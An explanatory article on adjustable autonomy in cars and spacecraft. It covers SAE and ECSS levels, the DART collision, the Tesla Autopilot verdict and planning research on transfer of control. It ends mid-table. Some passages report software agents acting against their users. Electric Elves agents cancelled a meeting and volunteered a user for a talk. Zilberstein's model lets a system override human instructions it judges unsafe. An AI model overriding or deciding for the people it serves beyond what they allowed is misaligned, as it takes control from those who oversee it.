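# Changing the autonomy of self-driving cars and spacecraft safely during operation

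## What does it mean to adjust a machine's autonomy?

Adjustable autonomy is the ability of a system to change, during operation, how much it decides without people. Most spacecraft have it in some form, and so do many cars with driving automation. A car may drive itself along a motorway and return control to its driver at the exit. A space probe may follow a list of commands from Earth for weeks and then, when a component fails, shut down its instruments without waiting for permission. Engineers say that such a system moves between levels of autonomy, each of which is a defined division of work between machine and people. For example, the machine may act alone, under supervision or only after approval. A transfer of control occurs when a decision, or the controls themselves, pass from machine to person or from person to machine.

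In an early definition from NASA, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, described a system that can change to one of many levels of autonomy while it operates. They contrasted it with the many machines of the time that a user could run only automatically or by hand. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, focused on single decisions, which software typically hands to a human user in key situations. The two definitions overlap but are not identical. For Dorais and colleagues, a rover told to look for layering in a rock works at a higher level than one told to drive ten metres straight ahead, even if no decision passes between rover and human.

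### A car and a rover

SAE International (2021), the engineers' association whose J3016 document supplies the usual vocabulary for driving automation, gives the example of a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane markings. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map, its other sensors and the position of the vehicle ahead until the lines reappear. A little later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature issues a transition demand, which is the automated driving system's request that the driver take over (SAE International calls this a "request to intervene"). The car keeps driving for several seconds while the person looks up and finds the wheel. The person's return to driving is called a takeover.

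Visible lane markings are part of this feature's operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work. SAE International does not count every brief lapse in these conditions as leaving the domain, and leaves it to the driving system to determine when a change is serious enough to need a response. So the division of work continued through the first faded stretch and ended at the second.

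Suppose a rover on Mars is driving towards a rock and choosing its own path around obstacles. One wheel meets more resistance than the software predicted. The cause might be loose sand or a failing motor, and the software cannot determine which, so it stops the rover. Nobody on Earth could have steered the rover clear in time, because a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Mars and return, as Dorais and colleagues point out. By stopping, the rover has lowered its own autonomy from choosing a route to waiting for people to study the data and send a new plan.

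The rover can usually stand still safely, but a car in fast traffic cannot. This difference shapes the state each machine falls back to when it cannot continue safely. A vehicle falls back to the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that it may reach by stopping in its lane or by leaving traffic first. A spacecraft enters safe mode, which keeps power, temperature and communication secure while it waits for instructions. ECSS is the body through which European space agencies and industry agree common rules. Its current standard, *Space segment operability* (2025), requires a spacecraft to be able to sustain safe mode alone for significantly longer than the ground needs to react.

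### Seconds, phases and years

A takeover lasts seconds, but other changes follow the phases of a trip or a mission, and people can plan them in advance. With a traffic-jam feature, for example, the driver steers to the motorway, engages the feature in dense traffic and drives again once the traffic clears. A parking feature may let the driver get out at the entrance and leave the car to find a space. In the Mars base that Dorais and colleagues imagined, rovers collect soil by themselves until a sample merits a closer look, and then a crew member operates the cameras and the arm. The crew also switches off automatic control of the life-support machinery for calibration or repair. European mission designers set separate limits on how quickly ground control may have to respond in critical and non-critical phases.

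The slowest changes take months or years. For example, a company may widen the operational design domain to include rain or a new city, send out a software update, or remove the safety driver, the employee who sits in a vehicle during trials ready to take over. The developer, rather than anyone in the car, makes these changes for a whole fleet, often with a regulator's consent. It usually justifies them with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, takes this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

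Software updates can change a car's autonomy while looking like routine maintenance. Chinese carmakers routinely sold cars with powerful hardware and then added driving features month by month. In City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, explains that under new mandatory standards, any update that affects autonomous driving control must first pass safety validation, including road tests.

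Slow changes also determine which fast ones occur. If the manufacturer of the motorway feature develops a version that can drive without lane markings, the second faded stretch no longer produces a transition demand. The driver then takes over one time fewer and may be less practised when the next takeover comes.

### The levels in use

SAE International defines six levels of driving automation by who performs the driving task and who responds when the system can no longer perform it. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to events on it, but not choosing the destination or departure time. ECSS defines four levels of autonomy, E1 to E4, for how a spacecraft carries out its normal mission.

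| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Car 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment, at most | Drive |
| Car 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and supervise |
| Car 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise |
| Car 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its domain | Stay ready to take over on demand |
| Car 4 | As 3, and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | Ride as passengers, if aboard |
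| Car 5 | As 4, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Ride as passengers, if aboard |
| Spacecraft E1 | Obeys the ground; stores some commands for safety | Control operations in real time |
| Spacecraft E2 | Carries out a stored schedule | Plan the operations and load the schedule |
| Spacecraft E3 | Responds to events and runs stored procedures | Prepare the procedures and their triggers |
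| Spacecraft E4 | Re-plans its own activities to reach goals | Set the goals |

The car and spacecraft levels do not match row by row. On the car scale, the important changes come at Level 3, where the person may stop watching the road, and at Level 4, where the person no longer has to take over when something goes wrong. The European space scale has no equivalent changes because it ranks how abstract an instruction the craft can follow, from an immediate command to a goal, and does not cover emergency behaviour. In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) tried to combine the two approaches by defining six spacecraft levels modelled on those for cars. Even at their Level 0, the craft can switch itself into safe mode. At their Level 3, it handles faults without approval, but ground controllers must still approve its mission plans.

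SAE International treats its levels as discrete, with nothing between 2 and 3, but some marketing implies otherwise. City News Service gives "L2.9 smart driving" as a slogan from Chinese car launches. The phrase suggests a car that very nearly drives itself, whereas a person using a Level 2 feature has to watch the road the entire time. Some of the confusion arises because SAE International wrote the taxonomy for technical experts, while the media and the public now use it as well, as Kim (2026) observes. For instance, a level describes the role that the design assigns, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of behaviour. A driver who stares at a phone while using a Level 1 cruise control is neglecting the role of driver, but still has it.

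### Who can start a change

According to Dorais and colleagues, a person, another system or the machine itself may adjust a machine's level of autonomy. In practice, raising autonomy generally takes more agreement than lowering it.

At Level 3, the driver decides whether to engage the automated driving feature, but the feature permits this only inside its operational design domain. Either can end automated driving alone. The feature does so by issuing a transition demand and then disengaging after an appropriate time, while a driver's request to disengage takes effect immediately. At Level 4, by contrast, the system may delay a passenger's request to disengage, and it gives up the driving task only once the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver has begun to drive. This is presumably because a passenger who has been asleep is not ready to take over a moving car.

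ECSS gives people on the ground more control than the spacecraft. They must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and during normal operations a function they have switched off stays off until they restore it. The spacecraft can enter safe mode by itself, but recovery takes place under ground control.

### Why a level describes a function in given conditions

A single car can have a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 1 lane-centring feature and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. Its level at any moment depends on which features the driver has engaged, so SAE International classifies features rather than whole vehicles, except for vehicles built only for driverless use. The international version, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), contains the same rule. ISO/SAE began revising the document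 in August 2023.

The conditions a driving feature is designed for, called its operational design domain, matter as much as its level of automation. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore describes a feature by both its level and its domain. The manufacturer declares both, and an outsider cannot determine the level by watching the car. The limits of the domain are not always the limits of the technology, since a manufacturer may also set them to suit its revenue or its tolerance for risk.

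A spacecraft's autonomy can also differ from one function to another. ECSS has a separate two-step scale for data storage, so a craft might follow a fixed schedule yet store all its data without help. A craft in safe mode stops its normal mission but keeps its fault protection working, so it would be odd to call it simply more or less autonomous. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that a craft be able to survive in safe mode for ten days longer than the longest period in which the Sun disrupts radio contact.

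The human-factors researcher Raja Parasuraman and colleagues divide autonomy more finely. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) summarises their framework, which assigns a separate level from 1 to 10 to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The rover with the dragging wheel would score high for detecting the resistance and low for choosing a way out.

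A decision can pass to a person without changing the vehicle's level of automation. SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote employee looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. This is remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle continues to drive itself. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from the term. AVSC (2026), an American industry consortium, calls remote assistance an important operational function for Level 4 and 5 vehicles and has published guidance on training the people who provide it. The vehicle stays at Level 4 throughout because it does all the driving, so its level does not show that a person decided whether the trip could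 continue.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for cars, partly because it obscures their dependence on people and systems outside the vehicle. Space engineers use the word freely, but ECSS defines on-board autonomy as the capability to manage operations without help from the ground for a given period. A spacecraft may therefore be autonomous for ten days and need instructions on the eleventh.

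### From supervisory control to adjustable autonomy

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues credit the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-workers with introducing levels of autonomy. The usual reference is a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It describes supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer occasional instructions and the computer senses and acts continuously. The report defines ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone.

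Designers mostly picked a level of autonomy and built the machine to it. In the late 1990s, NASA researchers took up the idea of changing that level during operation, with a crewed mission to Mars in mind. They were trying to solve a labour problem. Dozens of people monitored the space shuttle's systems around the clock, but the outline schedule for a 600-day stay on Mars allowed each crew member only one hour a day for monitoring, maintenance and repair combined. In a 90-day test in a closed chamber at Johnson Space Center, a crew of four had spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair alone, even with continuous support from the ground and only a small subset of the equipment a Mars base would need.

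The machinery would therefore have to run itself nearly all the time, but the crew would still have to be able to step in at any level, from taking over a whole rover to using only its camera while it drove on. Dorais and colleagues wanted to give people as much control as possible when they intervened, while making intervention necessary as rarely as possible. They presented two NASA control systems, Remote Agent and 3T, as ways to do this. They also argued that it is simpler to design a system that can call on a person for help than one that can handle every situation alone. That argument holds only if the help arrives. Scerri and colleagues later focused on cases where the person answers too late or not at all, and software that has handed over the decision keeps waiting.

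## Why change autonomy during operation, and what do mistakes cost?

No single level of autonomy suits every situation a machine meets, although keeping to one level would avoid transfers of control. A highly autonomous machine goes on acting after conditions have changed beyond what its software can handle, while one with little autonomy keeps stopping for instructions from people who are busy, far away or asleep.

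Too little autonomy slows a rover on Mars. With a 40-minute round trip for radio signals, a rover that needed approval for every move could make at most 36 moves in 24 hours, even if someone on Earth always replied instantly. On a road, a driverless car that stops whenever it needs an answer also holds up the traffic behind it, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

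Giving a system too much autonomy tends to cause damage faster than giving it too little. The American spacecraft DART and a Tesla on a Florida road both kept going when stopping would have prevented a collision.

### DART, a spacecraft that could not receive commands

NASA built DART, short for Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, to find MUBLCOM, a military communications satellite launched in 1999, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART could not receive commands, a choice "considered philosophically consistent" with demonstrating autonomy. Its level of autonomy was therefore fixed for the whole 24-hour mission. The software was mostly a timed sequence of preset commands, an approach the contractor, Orbital Sciences Corporation, carried over from its Pegasus rocket.

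DART reached orbit on 15 April 2005. The first eight hours went to plan, although ground operators noticed irregularities in the navigation. The software continually estimated the craft's position and speed and compared the estimate with sensor readings. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again from a GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, a known fault, but the team had never installed the software fix. Each restart therefore began with a wrong speed, the estimate drifted away again, and the software reset the estimate about once every three minutes. The wrong estimates caused unnecessary thruster firings.

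A different gain setting would have broken this cycle. The gain determines how heavily the software relies on measurements rather than on its own estimate. Engineers lowered it shortly before launch and, under pressure to keep the launch date, did not test the change adequately. Earlier simulations had missed the underlying problem because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly.

When DART left its waiting orbit, about 40 kilometres behind its target satellite, MUBLCOM, operators saw it using far more fuel than expected but could not intervene. DART was supposed to fly through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind MUBLCOM, to trigger full distance measurement by its close-range sensor. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on the sensor supplied MUBLCOM's direction but not its distance, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite without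 a reliable measure of how far away it was. The collision-avoidance software used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, that data placed DART 130 metres from MUBLCOM and backing away at 0.3 metres per second, when it was actually flying into the satellite at 1.5 metres per second.

Nobody knew at the time that DART and MUBLCOM had collided. Three minutes and 49 seconds later, DART began its programmed retirement because its software had calculated that the fuel was nearly gone. About 30% was left, enough for some more minutes of flight but not for the remaining objectives. MUBLCOM survived and returned to service in a higher orbit. DART met none of the 14 requirements for close-range work, which had been the main purpose of the mission.

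The evidence that the missing command link was to blame is indirect. Operators noticed the navigation trouble more than two hours before the impact, so with a link they might have had time to hold the craft at a safe distance while they studied the data. But if they had worked from the same wrong position data, they might also have misjudged the distance. The root causes that NASA published include schedule pressure, poorly documented software changes, and an inexperienced team that rejected expert advice, but not the lack of a link. Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told reporters that there was "not one single cause", according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006).

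### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had engaged Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on this type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

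The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that watching for stop signs was his job.

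Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them engage it on roads like this one, so the driver had to enforce the operational design domain. The car did withdraw Autopilot from inattentive drivers, which the order calls a "strikeout", but they could restore it almost at once. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot engaged. On his last drive, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

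The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, later criticised Autopilot for combining weak controls on its use with a strong ability to steer and brake. Tesla responded with a recall. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the recall's remedy would probably have suspended McGee's access to Autopilot on the day of the crash. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in any car, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

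In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owes 33% of these sums plus $200 million in punitive damages, a total of about $243 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking that court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness rather than a defect caused the crash.

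Much of the appeal concerns what a carmaker has to build. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had geofencing (blocking Autopilot by location), a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of these was customary in 2019, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would make a car more likely to brake unnecessarily. The objection to braking is reasonable, since a car that stops unnecessarily may be hit from behind. The argument about custom is less persuasive for geofencing and driver monitoring, because the National Transportation Safety Board, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash from 2016, had urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to detect more effectively whether the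 driver was engaged.

The victims' side argues that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The evidence is mixed. McGee said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, but he also said he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

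The punitive award is probably the part of the verdict most likely to change. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm and policy centre, argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards and worked to reduce misuse. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million. The business groups also warn that such verdicts are an "innovation tax". Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, arguing that liability gives companies a reason to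 make safer products. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from one verdict which is larger.

### How the losses differ

| Loss | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DART, cost as proposed | $47 million | NASA |
| DART, final cost | $110 million | NASA |
| DART, objectives met fully or in part | 11 of 27 | NASA |
| Benavides, Tesla's share of compensatory damages | $19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo | Claims Journal |
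| Benavides, punitive damages | $200 million | Claims Journal |
| Crashes that NHTSA noted after the Autopilot recall | 20 | U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida |

When an uncrewed spacecraft fails, the owner usually loses a single machine that nobody can reach to repair, as happened with the Japanese astronomy satellite Hitomi. The loss is roughly the money the owner spent, plus the knowledge the mission would have produced. A failure can also endanger other people's property, as DART's collision with the MUBLCOM satellite showed, but DART injured nobody.

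A car's price, however, doesn't limit the harm it can do. The verdict for one crash was more than twice the cost of the whole DART mission, without adjusting for inflation. The people harmed in that crash had not bought the car or agreed to supervise it, and neither had the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A company's losses can also go far beyond a lawsuit, as they did for the robotaxi developer Cruise after one of its cars injured a pedestrian.

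The other large difference is that many cars share one design, so a weakness in how the car hands responsibility to its driver exists in every copy. DART was a one-time project, and its investigators therefore proposed no specific changes to its design. NHTSA found crashes with late or no evasive action by the driver across all versions of Tesla's hardware, and the 20 crashes in the table happened after the recall that was meant to address the problem. But a fleet also supplies data for correcting its faults. Tesla uses data from its customers to improve Autopilot, whereas the builder of a single spacecraft may learn what was wrong only after losing it.

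### What space engineers think about handing over control

People choosing a spacecraft's level of autonomy weigh these losses against development costs and what operators will accept. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024) gives first results from interviews with five professionals in the space-robotics industry. A fuller paper by the same team, *Robot, Take the Joystick*, uses the same interviews, which took place in November 2023. The five came from different companies, and most had engineering backgrounds and now managed projects or companies. The interviews are useful mainly as a record of the reasons managers give, because the sample is too small to show how common any view is and leaves out most of the operators affected by the decisions.

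They disagreed most about money. One compared developing autonomy to "spending $100 to save a nickel" and said very expensive missions were under pressure to include only as much autonomy as was strictly necessary. Another, who worked on satellite servicing, expected early spending on autonomy to pay off heavily later, and pointed out that under human control a company has to hire and train staff for rare events. The two views are compatible if the number of missions differs, because development costs can be spread across a series of servicing craft but not across a one-off spacecraft.

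Several of the five interviewees worried more about people than about software. One did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant." Another would not trust an operator's decisions until they had developed a feel for how objects move in space. Yet the interviewees also wanted people to check a satellite's sensor data, because failures in space are costly. One thought that many in the industry had a false sense of security about autonomy.

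Some companies gave people control for reasons other than safety. One let operators abort a craft's operations to build trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. On another project, astronauts received tasks the machine didn't need them for, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. Smith and colleagues conclude that designers should limit direct intervention to situations that require it and look for other ways to let people vet the machine's decisions. This qualifies the lesson of DART, because a command link is useful only if the person using it understands the situation better than the software does and the craft can recover from the command.

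One interviewee planned to raise autonomy in steps. The first mission with a new technology would rely heavily on human control, and the company would use data from that mission to help build the software for later ones.

### Setting the level by the cost of failure

DART's navigation fault recurred throughout the mission. At 40 kilometres from the target it wasted fuel, and at 200 metres it contributed to a collision. The fault was at least as common at long range, but it did more harm near the target, so there was a good case for giving the craft less freedom there. For example, its designers could have made it wait a kilometre away until it had a reliable distance reading or, if it had been given a command link, until an operator approved the approach. The mission plan already included pauses at set positions, but they were part of the sensor tests.

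Whether a mistake can be undone matters separately from how much harm it does. If a rover stops for no good reason, it loses some time and then receives a new plan. Nobody can undo a collision in orbit or a death at the roadside. When waiting does little harm and a wrong action would have permanent effects, it makes sense for the machine to ask a person even if it is probably right. When waiting is dangerous, as it may be in fast traffic, the machine needs the authority to act before anyone answers.

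The number of machines also affects how small the probability of a failure has to be. Suppose a software fault causes a serious crash once in every million trips. A single owner will almost certainly never experience it, but a fleet making 100,000 trips a day will have such a crash about every ten days. In contrast, a mission with one spacecraft has no later flights over which to spread a loss.

The probability of failure is often the hardest of these quantities to estimate in advance. Tests of DART's software did not reveal the repeated resets, but the team knew before launch that a collision could end the mission and that nobody on the ground could intervene. Designers who cannot reliably estimate the chance of failure can often still judge what a failure would destroy and whether anyone could correct it, and they can limit the machine's autonomy accordingly.

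## How can a machine decide how much to do alone?

A machine can choose between acting alone and asking a person by comparing the expected loss of each option. To calculate an option's expected loss, it multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds the results.

This example uses invented numbers. A driverless car approaches an object in its lane, which may be an empty bag or a lump of concrete. If the car decides alone, it makes a serious mistake with probability 0.02. A mistake counts as a loss of 1,000 units, so deciding alone has an expected loss of 20. The car could instead ask a remote employee, who makes a mistake with probability 0.005, for an expected loss of 5, but every second of waiting adds a loss of 1. If the employee takes 5 seconds on average to answer, asking has a total expected loss of 10, so the car should ask. If the employee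 takes 20 seconds on average, the total is 25, so the car should decide alone.

Asking the employee is worth an average wait of up to 15 seconds, because the employee's better judgement saves 15 units. This limit rises with the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty were 10,000 units, the limit would be 150 seconds.

The car may also be able to pull over and end the trip. Suppose this carries a penalty of 12 units, which accounts for the delay and a small risk that another car hits it.

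| Option | Expected cost, 5-second average wait | Expected cost, 20-second average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 20 | 20 |
| Ask and wait | 10 | 25 |
| Pull over | 12 | 12 |

With the slower employee, pulling over is now the best option. The figure of 12 would be far too low on a busy motorway without a hard shoulder and too high for a rover on flat ground.

A real machine rarely has the numbers it needs for this decision: its own error rate in the particular situation, the person's error rate, and the time the person will take to answer. Researchers have worked mainly on what a machine should do when the person may never answer, and on how it can learn from experience which situations people will let it handle alone.

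### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

Scerri and colleagues encountered the problem of unanswered requests in an office system called Electric Elves. It gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. The first version learned from examples when to pass a decision to its user, but it then waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

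The team added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent decided by itself. This led to new failures. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a talk that he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Permanently handing a decision to a person fails if the person does not answer. A fixed time limit returns the decision to the software agent, even when the agent's judgement is poor and a mistake would be serious. Scerri and colleagues therefore had the agent plan a sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent may ask a person, gain time, ask again and finally decide alone. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let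 the agent decide", and D stands for a step that gains time, such as postponing a meeting. A car might gain time by slowing down.

To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each one. For the strategy "ask, then decide alone at time T", the calculation is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, including the damage from wrong ones, and W(t) is the penalty for delaying the decision until t. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the remaining term covers those in which the agent has to decide. An action that gains time adds a separate fixed penalty and returns W to a lower value from an earlier time.

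Under the model, the agent should take a decision back when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement. In the example of the car and the bag, suppose that an answer is equally likely to arrive in every second, with an average wait of 5 seconds. After 30 seconds of silence, the expected further wait is still 5 seconds, and the person's judgement is still worth 15 units. The car should go on waiting, because it cannot recover the 30 units it has already lost.

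Taking the decision back makes sense when delay becomes more harmful with time, or when the lack of an answer is informative. Suppose the employee is at the desk half the time, with an average answer time of 5 seconds, and busy the other half, with an average of 60. The car cannot detect which. Waiting as long as necessary now gives an average loss of 37.5 units, far more than the 20 for deciding alone. Asking, then deciding alone if no answer comes within 5 seconds, reduces the average loss to about 18.6. After 5 seconds without an answer, there is a 71% chance that the employee is busy, so waiting longer is a poor choice.

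Delaying a decision to give a person more time to answer is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate. Someone who is very unlikely to reply will probably not use the extra time, and someone who replies quickly doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues also proved that no fixed number of delays is best in every situation. Any number can be optimal, depending on how much harm waiting does, how long answers take and how good the decisions are.

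They calculated what several strategies were worth for different meetings. Higher values are better.

| Situation | Agent decides | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

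For a small meeting, asking first and then deciding is worth much more than deciding at once. For a large meeting with an absent user, asking gains nothing, because the agent will probably have to decide anyway. The enormous negative numbers result from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, which makes any strategy without an end point look catastrophic, so they should not be taken literally. In a separate test on randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When the penalty for waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there.

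The agents used a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan under uncertainty, instead of solving these equations directly. In such a process, the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, which covered details such as the user's location, the time and how often the agent had already postponed the meeting. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes, and its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

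This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from comparing two versions of a system within one research group that included the people who built it. The users also adapted to the agents. Some began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

Raising the penalty for a mistake doesn't always make a machine consult people more. As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, their agent asked its user more often at first and then less often. The agent can risk a mistake when the penalty is small, and it can safely leave the meeting time alone when the penalty is very large. It needs the user most when the penalty is between these extremes.

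Users could also set rules in advance that overrode the calculation. For example, they could forbid the agent from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting, or from moving any meeting to lunchtime. The planner then looked for the best strategy that followed every rule.

### Staying safe until someone answers

A planner that scores everything on a single scale will accept some risk of disaster if it saves enough time. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) proposes instead that the machine should first make sure it can still be helped, and only then look for the most efficient way to its goal.

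Zilberstein distinguishes two kinds of machine that need occasional human help. A type I system, such as the Mars rover Curiosity, leaves that help out of its plans and stops and waits when it needs it. A type II system includes possible human actions, and the uncertainty about them, in its plans. A robot vacuum cleaner of this type could plan to clean the ground floor, text its owner to ask to be carried upstairs, and then continue cleaning.

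Either kind of system may reach a dead end, a state from which it cannot achieve its goal even with human help. For example, a rover may have a flat battery that it can no longer charge. Any other state is called a live state. Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always maintains a safe state, given a model of human behaviour in which people may be slow to act but eventually do.

A strong system has to cope with human delay and error. It may have to idle to give people more time, and it may have to override an instruction that would lead to a dead end. The machine therefore sometimes makes the final decision, and it could be wrong about what counts as a dead end, as DART would have been.

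The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of human behaviour is. If the model assumes that the driver always wakes up within a minute, a car can be classed as strong and still leave the road when the driver has fainted. Zilberstein acknowledges that no complete model of human cognition exists, that people learn and tire, and that their response depends on what else they are doing.

Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, applied these ideas to a car that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones. In their model, the state of the trip includes who is in control as well as where the car is. Each action combines a driving manoeuvre with a choice of who should be in control next. The car's attempt to hand over control succeeds only with a certain probability. A state is live if whoever is in control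 can drive there. The car may therefore have to start handing over control well before the end of the last road it can manage.

A route planner chooses roads, assigning each attempted transfer of control a known probability of success. A second planner calculates those probabilities and decides, from second to second, which messages to send to the driver. It estimates the driver's state from noisy sensors and tracks the time left and the last message sent. It can send more insistent messages, but the model includes a penalty for the driver's growing annoyance. If the driver doesn't respond, the planner aborts the transfer and the car pulls over.

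The two planners affect each other. A slightly longer route may be better if it gives the driver more time to take over or avoids the need for a takeover. Wray and colleagues illustrated the method with a driving simulator in which the car asks a busy driver to take over. They also tested the model on OpenStreetMap road data from ten cities and reported benefits from sharing the driving. Road data cannot show how a driver will respond to a message, so this test supports the route planning more than the assumed odds of a successful takeover.

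The safety guarantee also depends on the car always being able to abort a transfer safely. That assumption is reasonable on a road with a wide shoulder but doubtful in a tunnel or the middle lane of a motorway. If pulling over can fail, the planner has to treat it as another action with an uncertain outcome, and the car is no longer strong in Zilberstein's sense.

### Learning when to act alone

The methods above assume the machine's abilities are known. But a developer can test a car on dry motorways and still not know how well it will handle a particular junction in another town. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner, called a competence-aware system, that starts with cautious limits and learns from people's reactions where it can loosen them.

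Their main example has four levels of autonomy, which are different from the SAE levels for cars.

| Level | What happens when the system plans an action | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A person carries out the action | None |
| 1, verified | The system asks first, and acts only if the person approves | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | The system acts while a person watches, ready to take control | Override or no feedback |
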